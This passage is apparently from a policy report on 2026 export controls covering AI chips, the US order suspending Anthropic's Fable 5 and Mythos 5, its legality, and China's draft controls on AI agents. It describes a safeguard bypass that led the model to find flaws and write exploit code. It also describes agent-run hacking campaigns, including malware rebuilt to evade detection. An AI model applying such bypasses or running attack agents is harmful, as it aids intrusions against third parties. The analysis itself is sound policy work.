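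Apart from the data-centre control, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The United States considers the risk of diversion higher in these countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send Commerce monthly reports, so an American cloud company can build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. These American companies must still comply with section 744.24. Holland & Knight also report a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but most accounts mention only the first five countries.

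Fedasiuk describes the four Southeast Asian countries as hubs for chips that are on their way to China or rented to Chinese developers. He finds Brazil harder to explain, but notes that it has less strict rules on disclosing who operates a business. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce can add more countries and has threatened import restrictions against states that tolerate evasion. UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore’s Megaspeed* reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called US conduct in the case an abuse of export controls that interfered in China's cooperation with other countries. Malaysia depends on American decisions about chips in its own data centres, although it had no part in making the rule.

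The rule also tightens controls on a third route, the production of Chinese-designed chips at foreign factories. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and the 4E091 control on model weights. The repeal changed little in practice because the government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, but it removed the only classification the United States had written specifically for the weights of advanced AI models.

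Commerce will decide applications case by case, and as of early December 2026 it was too soon to tell how many it would grant. A strict reading could close most of the rental market to Chinese developers, while a lenient one would mainly give the US government a record of who rents what. Fedasiuk expects the result to depend on enforcement. The Bureau will have to check claims about ownership and use in data centres worldwide, relying partly on suppliers that earn money from the sales.

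### From chips to training runs and agents

Dividing 12,000,000 TPP by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. That is the peak speed of about 750 H100s. Chips in a large training run reach perhaps 40% of their peak, because they spend time waiting for data from one another. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule's control on weights began, would take:

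10^26 / (0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds

With the threshold number of H100s, training with 16-bit numbers would take about ten and a half years. Using 8-bit numbers could in principle halve the time, but five years is still far too long when models become outdated within months. Finishing in 90 days with 16-bit numbers would require about 32,000 H100s, more than 40 times the threshold.

A company just below the threshold therefore cannot train a leading model from scratch. In 90 days it could do about 2% of the computation required. That is probably enough to adapt an existing open-weight model, for example by training it further on hacking tasks.

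Running agents needs far less computing power. A model does about two operations for every parameter (a learned number) that it uses to produce a token. Suppose an open-weight model uses 40 billion parameters per token, which means 80 billion operations. Chips that produce text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, so suppose they reach only 10% of their peak, or 10^14 operations a second. Each chip then produces about 1,250 tokens a second, and 758 chips produce about 950,000. If an agent writes 50 tokens a second, the number that can run at once is:

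950,000 / 50 = 19,000 agents

The model size, the 10% and the agent's speed are all assumptions, and the result could easily be several times too high or too low. A larger model would reduce it. Long tasks would too, because the chips have to read and store each agent's history as well as write new text. Waiting would raise it, because agents often wait for a tool to finish and other agents can use the chips in the meantime. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, 1,900 agents could work at once, more than twice the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face. With AISI's largest budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, agents on the same chips could make about 800 attempts a day on its simulated company network, or 80 if the estimate is ten times too high.

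The threshold suits its stated purpose. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule as aiming to undermine the ability of companies in countries of concern "to train advanced SI models" (SI, for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). A training run that needs 32,000 chips is hard to hide below a limit of 758. Smuggling is the greater danger to that purpose. At an assumed $40,000 each, the $2 billion worth of chips in the Megaspeed allegation would number 50,000, enough for such a run if one developer had them all in one place.

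The same threshold does little to limit agents, partly because they do not need to run in one place. Chips training a single model must constantly exchange data, which is why the rule counts linked data centres together, but agents working on separate targets have little to exchange. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and run a fleet of agents at each without any operator crossing the threshold. If it used less than half of each operator's capacity, the older control would not apply either. Commerce could still send the suppliers is-informed letters, but only if it learned of the arrangement.

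A much lower threshold would not be practical. On the same assumptions, one chip can serve 25 agents, so a fleet of 1,000 needs 40 chips, or five ordinary servers. If the threshold were low enough to catch that fleet, data centres would have to investigate customers no bigger than a university department, and Commerce would have to review large numbers of licence applications for ordinary business.

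The rule also leaves out computing power rented inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. Many attackers need access to a model but no chips of their own. The group behind the GTG-1002 campaign ran its agents through accounts with Anthropic, and the French-speaking activist did so with stolen keys.

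## Controls on AI models and on access to them

To stop an attacker who needs no chips, a government has to control either the model or customers' access to it. The United States first did this in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreigner's access to two Anthropic models. The order ended after 18 days, before any court had decided whether export law covers a customer sending questions to a model and receiving answers.

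### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days before that order, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a framework with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may choose those partners together with officials.

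Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, welcomed the change because companies could take part without delaying their releases. He also said the framework was only for models with a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The order does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models, but it leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, and Commerce soon used one of them.

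On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released to a small number of organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was released to the general public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests they flag as dangerous. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way to bypass these safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The model found several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Defenders make the same request every day, but attackers can also use the resulting list of flaws.

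The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays Sacks's account that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the flaws were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for the government to check.

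Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another possible motive. According to a report from a single source, officials feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it through distillation (training one model on another's answers). Anthropic says the government never raised this concern.

Anthropic received the order, an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world and to the company's own foreign employees in the United States. A customer's later lawsuit claimed that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal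 penalties, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. About 100 organisations regained access, according to reports relayed in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because the government could name everyone who would use it.

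Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks in its models proactively. Anthropic says more specifically that it will give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, notify officials of serious bypasses and misuse, send them its threat reports before publication, and provide computing power for government tests. These commitments are not licence conditions, because no licence requirement remains, so Commerce's most direct response to a breach would be another letter.

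Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless programming requests more often. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). The real danger is smaller because repeated refusals may draw Anthropic's attention. The company also says the answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need.

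### The lawsuit and the framework

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It had built its product with Fable 5, and its programmers in Canada lost access, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, chief executive Arthur Rothrock said he sued because the government could issue a similar order against another developer, such as OpenAI.

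Legion voluntarily dropped the case within days of the order's end, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Anthropic was not a party. No judge ruled on the arguments, so the next company to receive such a letter will have no precedent to rely on. The letter will also be hard to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution, not merely that the decision was unreasonable.

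The White House said that it had finished the voluntary framework, a general procedure for later models, by the deadline of 1 August. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That matters to Britain's AISI, which helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release.

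Conner's phrase "de facto licensing" has some support. On the day of the partial exemption, another AI developer said it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote when Fable returned that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. No law requires approval for new models, however, and Mondaq notes that the executive order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Developers now have good reason to join the voluntary framework, though joining may not protect them. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards before the launch and still received the letter three days afterward.

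The government has not published what would trigger another order. Hoefer describes two possible tests. Officials could ask whether a model lets an adversary do something that other available models do not, or they could control any model with a dangerous ability, even if that ability is common. Anthropic's defence succeeds only under the first test. Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards the second, which is easier to apply because officials need not know what every rival model can do.

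The best argument for the broader test is that a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread. This argument is more persuasive for weights than for access, because a company can switch off a hosted model. Anthropic did so within hours, though it could not recall the answers customers already had. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale for bypasses, and one proposed criterion is how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools. A government that used the scale would therefore adopt part of Anthropic's view.

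Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a clear and transparent process. A narrower proposal is before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. According to CyberScoop, it would let the US cybersecurity agency order leading developers to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The bill responds to AI agents that broke into other companies.

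### Whether the order was lawful

Commerce's case depends on three claims: that a model is "technology" under the Regulations, that answering a prompt "releases" it, and that the two provisions cited in the letter allow a rule covering every foreigner in the world.

Under the Regulations, "technology" means know-how for some other item, such as the plans for a missile engine. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce did not identify any controlled item that Fable or Mythos is needed for. The definition includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and has nothing to do with AI. Model weights fit the definition better, and Rozenshtein calls them the actual technology. But a hosted model's weights never leave the provider's servers, so a control on weights alone would affect Anthropic's foreign staff and not its customers. To reach customers, Commerce had to treat the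 running model as technology, which it had never done before.

Anthropic might also have used an exception for software that its maker has distributed widely. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this defense plausible. The defense is awkward to combine with the main objection to the order, that customers never received the software.

That objection concerns release. When an engineer shows a foreign colleague a controlled drawing, the colleague learns how to make the part. A Fable customer sends and receives text but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Commerce had accepted this reasoning for other online services in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, where it took the position that using software on a provider's servers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions since, and the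 opinions were still on the department's website when it sent the letter.

Commerce's rules contain two more obstacles to controlling access to AI models. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology to anyone. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A foreign engineer in Texas can therefore run a program even if the law would forbid them to read its source code. Using a model is more like running a program than reading its source code.

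Critics of the order also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. The bill would give Commerce power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests that the House thought Commerce lacked that power. This is weaker evidence than Commerce's own opinions. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law, and a vote in one chamber in 2026 is little evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

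The Harvard essay expects the government to object that a rival could collect enough answers to train a model with similar abilities, a process called distillation, so the abilities would leave the country even though the weights do not. The essay responds that a skilled programmer can likewise reconstruct source code from object code, yet the law excludes object code. This comparison helps customers abroad less than foreigners in the United States, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports, and sending object code across a border is still an export. A better response is that distillation takes a very large number of answers, so it could justify a limit on bulk use, but hardly a ban on a single question from a programmer in Canada.

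A better reply for the government is that some of the model's answers may themselves be technology. Rozenshtein suggests this could be true, for example, of answers that contain information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools. The user receives the answer, so it has clearly been released. If Anthropic's safeguards cannot reliably block such answers, Commerce can argue that it has to stop access altogether. The Harvard essay objects that the letter named the models, not their answers, and that answers nobody has requested yet are again only potential access. The reply also depends on how often Fable would have produced controlled information that was not already easy to obtain. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon report is poor evidence that this would have happened often.

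The claim to worldwide reach is also open to question. Section 744.22 of the Regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's hacking abilities give some factual basis for that fear, but finds no precedent for using the section against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The government could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can use an account in Canada or a stolen key. But the letter required no licence for Americans, and an officer with a stolen key could just as easily use an American account.

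The other provision, section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It is the firmer basis for a worldwide rule because it has no list of countries and mentions letters to individual companies as one way to impose such controls. But it applies only to technologies that have gone through the Act's interagency review. That review must consider foreign progress, so Kimi K2.7's reported success with the same flaws would count against a control.

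A court would probably have accepted Commerce's judgement of the danger but rejected its theory of release. American judges rarely question the executive on national security facts, but since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* they have had to interpret statutes for themselves. Section 744.24, the later rule on rented computing power, avoids part of the problem because it applies the licence requirement to the chips, which do cross a border.

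Other legal powers would not have solved the problem easily. Treasury sanctions already forbid providing some cloud services to Russia, so sanctions law can cover a service even when no technology is released. But the statute behind many sanctions protects "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable and its answers fell into that category. Commerce could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know in advance which models it covered. Mayer Brown suggests placing such a control in a temporary category for newly controlled items.

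### Hard cases

Suppose an Indian citizen on a work visa can open the file of weights at an American AI company. The Harvard essay says this is probably a release of technology. However, weights resemble the object code that the deemed-export rule excludes, because nobody can tell how a model works by reading billions of numbers. Until its repeal, the Diffusion Rule removed this doubt by classifying certain weights as technology. If the employee emailed the file to Bangalore, that would be an export whether or not anyone could read it, but Commerce would still need a control that required a licence for that export.

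Strict rules for foreign employees could also be self-defeating. Rozenshtein warns that they might exclude some of the researchers needed to repair a model's safeguards, and foreign staff make up a large part of the American AI workforce. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence companies already use to screen staff, restrict access to sensitive systems and record who uses them. Such plans are fairly practical inside one company because the employer knows its employees' nationalities, whereas Anthropic did not know its customers' nationalities.

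A foreign customer's agent is harder to classify. Suppose a programmer in Toronto runs a scaffold on a laptop, and the scaffold calls a model in a Virginia data centre 300 times to complete one task. Each call would have needed a licence under the June order, but not under the older advisory opinions. If the programmer instead uses an American company's product that calls the model in the background, the provider sees an American customer and may not know that a Canadian is using the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for internal tools, sales platforms and code systems that called Fable or Mythos in this way.

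Agents are also hard to treat as exports because much of what they supply is work. If a customer orders an agent running in the United States to break into a hospital in Thailand, the customer gets the hospital's records, while the agent sends mostly commands out of the country. Some commands may contain controlled attack code, but an agent that logs in with a stolen password does not have to transfer any controlled knowledge.

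Section 744.6 of the Regulations comes closer to addressing the problem. It restricts the support, including services, that Americans may give to military intelligence agencies in certain countries. Commerce could use it against a provider that knowingly ran an agent for Chinese military intelligence. It would not affect the programmer in Toronto, and it is of little use when the provider does not know who its customer is.

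The case for calling a model's answer an export is much clearer when the answer contains controlled technical data. The State Department's rules on weapons and Commerce's rules on dual-use items both define such data by content, so it makes no difference whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute, an American research group, asked models from four leading US developers for information about several categories of weapons, using plain questions and no tricks to get past safeguards. Just Security reports that every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The researchers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the test shows only that the legal problem exists and provides little evidence of how useful the answers would be to an enemy.

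A model's answers can be subject to export controls even if it learned from public sources, though companies often assume otherwise. Public information is generally exempt, but a model can combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published, and a private reply to one customer is not publication. Just Security argues that the developer is usually the exporter of a hosted model's answers, because it runs the system and decides who gets access. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on intent, so a developer could be liable even if a customer tricked the model.

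A developer has no practical way to comply fully with export controls. An expert may need hours to decide whether a single technical answer is controlled, and the result can depend on who reads it. An answer that a Canadian in Canada may read without a licence might require one for a South African in the United States and be illegal to give to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their nationality and location. Blocking every topic that might be controlled would make the model useless for much ordinary engineering, and customers could switch to Chinese models. Because no filter will catch everything, the essay sensibly proposes strict requirements for the most dangerous subjects and more tolerance elsewhere.

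An agent that sends controlled data abroad without being told to raises fewer legal questions. Suppose an American radar company asks an agent to find a cheaper supplier for a part, and the agent emails controlled drawings to a factory in Vietnam to get a quotation. Sending the drawings is an export, and the company is probably the exporter because it held the drawings and gave the agent its email account. Not having ordered the export would not excuse the company from civil penalties, but it would probably protect it from criminal ones, which require a wilful violation. The civil rule is stricter than the Australian law that made the Medicare breach hard to prosecute.

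The same company could also break the rules if its agent passed the drawings to a model hosted abroad, even if no email left its network. The Regulations exempt some encrypted transfers, but the exemption would be unlikely to help because the model has to read the drawings unencrypted. The model's provider would usually not know that the drawings were controlled. The radar company can prevent both mistakes more reliably than the provider or Commerce can, by keeping the drawings away from any agent that can communicate outside the company's network without approval.

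## Controls on agents as a technology of their own

American rules on chips and models affect agents only indirectly, but China has proposed export controls that name agents explicitly. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which would add 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The entries for agents set numerical thresholds for abilities such as planning a long task or choosing among many tools.

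### A draft list and a duty already in force

The list is a draft, and the Ministry of Commerce took comments on it until 15 November (商务部, 2026). No new entry bans an export or requires a licence until the ministries adopt a final version. But the same announcement requires exports of the listed technologies to be registered from 16 October until the revised Catalogue takes effect, including exports that were already under way on 16 October.

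A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, before it licenses technology in China for use abroad, and before a foreign party becomes the owner or "actual controller" of such technology. The ministry can add other situations by notice. On the registration form, the company states who the parties are, where the technology is going, what it is for and roughly how much the deal is worth.

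Registration is a filing, not an approval (National Law Review, 2026), and the ministry expects exporters to work out for themselves whether their technology is on the list. A company can therefore register a sale and proceed unless another law prevents it.

*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that the list was still a proposal two days after comments closed. A revision that added battery technology took about six months, from a draft in January 2025 to the final version that July. An earlier revision took about a year. According to the lawyers 段, 鲁 and colleagues (2024) in *因时而变*, the ministries published the draft in late 2022 and the final version on 21 December 2023, after narrowing several entries in response to industry comments. Neither revision is a firm guide to the present timetable, because the 2023 one mostly loosened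 the rules, cutting the Catalogue from 164 entries to 134, and neither included interim registration. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no precedent for interim registration and suggests it is meant to give Beijing better data before the government decides what to license.

### The thresholds

*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) gives the draft's benchmarks for agents. A technology that meets all the conditions in any one row of this table would need an export licence.

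| Ability | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Task planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks; the breakdown is at least 80% accurate; at least 90% of subtasks succeed |
| Multi-agent coordination | Supports at least 60 agents working together; takes no more than twice as long as a single agent; at least 85% consistency |
| Tool use | Supports at least 200 third-party tools; chooses correctly at least 90% of the time; succeeds at least 90% of the time when combining three or more |
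| Game-theoretic decision-making | Decision depth of at least 20 steps, or at least 10 agents at once; responds within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units; beats 90% of humans on a standard game benchmark |

Game-theoretic decision-making means choosing moves when the result also depends on what opponents do, as in a battle or a strategy game.

The draft would prohibit exporting agents that reach these thresholds and are specifically or mainly for use in critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. The ban would probably cover an agent built to balance a power grid, but not a general office agent used by a power company.

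Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists two related entries on hacking. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code, adapts it to evade defences and produces variants that escape detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could attack the same kinds of sensitive system. The Russian group in Anthropic's September report did something similar when its agents rebuilt malware until security products stopped recognising it. The draft would also require a licence for AI-assisted technology for finding vulnerabilities if it exceeds certain benchmarks.

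An agent also needs a model, and the draft has separate entries for those. A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model passes any of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export.

The operations test has the same threshold as the American control on model weights, which Washington never enforced. It currently covers no models, since the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to estimates cited by ChinaTalk. Four recent Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters, among them Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The top-ten test could cover many more models. It applies to rankings by overall performance, specialised ability,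 number of calls, safety or training efficiency, so a fairly weak model could qualify because it is popular. The draft does not say whose rankings count.

Separate entries in the draft would ban the export of any model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and then offered as a service. They would require a licence for the same kind of model if it was trained on "important data", a less sensitive class.

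Chinese developers may already be adjusting to the draft. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models before release, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship without publishing the weights. These decisions may also have other causes. Z.AI carried out security reviews before releasing a model in August, two months before the announcement, and Alibaba may want to earn more from its best model. According to ChinaTalk, the controls also give developers a reason to publish large models before the list is final, because technology that is already public is exempt.

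### Manus

The draft followed a dispute over Manus, a company that makes agents. Manus drew much attention in spring 2025 with a general-purpose agent developed in China. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Meta wanted to build the agent into its own products.

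Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks blocked the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. 荣 reports that a research institute at Fudan University criticised Manus's approach as "bathing-style" expansion, in which a company develops its technology in China, sets up a shell company in Singapore and sells the package to a large American company.

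Just over two weeks after the April decision, three Chinese agencies issued a policy on agents. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), this was the first time China systematically treated agents as something to govern in their own right, rather than just as another use of language models. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* interprets the blocked sale as a sign that Beijing now regards agents as a strategically sensitive industry.

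China stopped the Manus sale using its power over investment, which covers who buys a company. Announcement No. 48 would add a power over the technology itself. ChinaTalk writes that the registration trigger for a change of owner or controller "effectively codifies the Manus case", and that similar deals would need an export licence even if the company had moved abroad. ChinaTalk is probably right about Beijing's intention, but the present rules do not go that far. Registration alone would not have stopped Meta from buying Manus. Even under a final list, Manus would have needed a licence only if its agent had met one of the thresholds.

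The duty also applies more clearly to the move to Singapore than to the sale. Assigning code or patents to a Singapore company is a transfer of ownership, and letting that company use them is a licence, so either would have required registration. By the time Meta made its offer, Manus could have argued that its technology was no longer in China. If the duty had applied in 2025 and Manus had judged that its agent was covered, the ministry would have known about the move months before Meta's offer.

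### Four cases

Suppose a company in Shenzhen has built an agent that meets the draft's thresholds for planning and tool use.

**An interface sold abroad.** A retailer in Jakarta pays to send jobs over the internet to the agent, which runs on servers in China. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The ministry says the controls on models do not cover offering a restricted model through an interface, an app or an online service. Its answer does not mention agents separately, but the same test should give the same result. The retailer gets the agent's work while the technology stays in Shenzhen, so the company would need no licence. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, treated foreigners' access to a model as an export.

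**Local deployment in Singapore.** A bank in Singapore does not want to send customer records to China and asks to run the agent on its own servers. The company would have to deliver the code and perhaps the model's weights. For now it only has to register, but once the list is final it would need a licence. The existing procedure for restricted technologies would also require it to obtain a letter of intent before serious negotiations with the bank. If the company ran the agent on its own cloud servers in Singapore, it might qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry proposes for cases where the risks are relatively controllable. According to National Law Review, however, weights sent to a foreign data centre have still left China, even if customers there can only send questions. If the agent used Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, only the company's unpublished software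 would be subject to the controls.

The ministry also exempts "lightweight" local use of a model on customers' own devices, but it has not defined the word. A model on a phone presumably qualifies and one on a bank's servers presumably does not, but it is unclear whether a model on a powerful office workstation would.

**An open-source scaffold.** The company decides to publish its scaffold for anyone to use. DeepSeek did this in August with a developer preview of DeepSeek Harness, a framework that lets models use tools. It has since published a prototype in which one program, the Router, assigns jobs to many Workers, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel*. The August code was public before the announcement, so the controls would not apply to it.

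A first release is different, because software that nobody has published yet is not in the public domain. The ministry proposes automatic licences for open-sourcing restricted AI technology and says approval would be nearly immediate, but it has not published the procedure. It is less clear whether the registration duty applies. An open-source licence authorises people abroad to use the software, which, read literally, is one of the triggers for registration. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing. A company registering such a release could not name the recipients.

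If an American firm bought the Shenzhen company but left its staff, servers and code in China, no technology would cross the border, but the change of owner would still require registration. The American firm could probably buy a 10% stake without registration, since a minority investment that changes neither ownership nor actual control is not listed as a trigger. But National Law Review points out that the announcement does not define an actual controller, and extra rights attached to a small stake could mean that registration is required. If the company also made a high-performance agent for the armed forces, it might have to separate that business before it could sell the rest.

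### Beijing's reasons

The ministry says it wants to keep AI safe and under human control. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the ministry's warning that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use the listed technologies against critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. In published answers reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), the ministry describes the revision as routine, in line with international practice and not aimed at any country. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) argue that China, which used to depend on imported technology, now also exports its own and so has more to protect.

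Others see a wider purpose. "This is more than routine maintenance", the consultant Ryan Etzcorn says in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The article compares the draft with the addition of recommendation algorithms during the TikTok dispute. ChinaTalk points out that recent additions to the Catalogue mostly covered processing rare earths, magnets and battery materials, fields in which China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries. 荣, writing for a Chinese magazine, likewise says the list gives China a bargaining chip in international negotiations on AI.

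The safety explanation fits the hacking entries well but not much of the rest of the list. If Beijing mainly feared what foreigners might do with Chinese agents, it would have good reason to control access to them, because the GTG-1002 group needed only ordinary accounts. Providers can cut off such accounts, though, so the exemption for online services is defensible on safety grounds. But the rules on patents, licences and changes of ownership, like the entries on solar cells, look designed mainly to keep valuable technology under Chinese control.

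The two motives are compatible, and Chinese leaders do not separate them sharply. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". American officials have likewise defended the chip controls as a way both to keep chips from the Chinese military and to preserve a lead.

### Whether a controlled agent can be defined

Governments have tried to define dangerous software before, and their first definition covered much defensive work. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added entries on "intrusion software" to their shared control lists. They were responding to companies such as Italy's Hacking Team, which sold surveillance tools to repressive governments.

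To meet the definition, software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures. It also had to extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that the program would carry out instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, so travelling with an infected laptop did not break the rules.

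The last category caused most of the problems. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser often writes a short program to prove that an attacker could exploit it, then sends the program and an explanation to the browser's maker. The program can meet the definition of intrusion software, and the explanation can count as technology for developing it. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in May 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of export licences. Hacking contests are also meant to get flaws repaired, but that year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from one in Japan because of the legal difficulty of handling the flaws that contestants found.

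Commerce abandoned its proposal, and the United States asked the other members to change the text. In December 2017 they exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". The United States did not apply its own version until March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

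The 2013 definition described a technique that attackers and defenders both use. The amendment worked better because it also depended on why someone was sharing the information. China's entry on finding vulnerabilities could have the same problem as the 2013 definition, since an agent searches for a flaw the same way whether its user wants to repair or exploit it. The entry is narrower than the 2013 text in one respect, because it covers the technology for finding flaws and would probably not stop a researcher from reporting a flaw to a foreign company. But the simplified procedures that Akin lists do not mention defensive security work, though some of it could qualify as joint research using foreign resources.

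Agents are harder to define than intrusion software because most of them have no particular purpose. The draft therefore relies on measured abilities, which depend on the whole system. Suppose a scaffold succeeds on 88% of subtasks with one model. With a better model, the rate rises to 92% and crosses the threshold, although the scaffold is unchanged. An exporter who sells the scaffold without a model would have to know which model to test it with. The result also depends on the choice of subtasks, and the benchmarks as 荣 gives them do not name a set of tasks.

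The planning threshold is also lower than it sounds. If each of 20 subtasks succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent cannot retry, the chance of completing the whole chain is:

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

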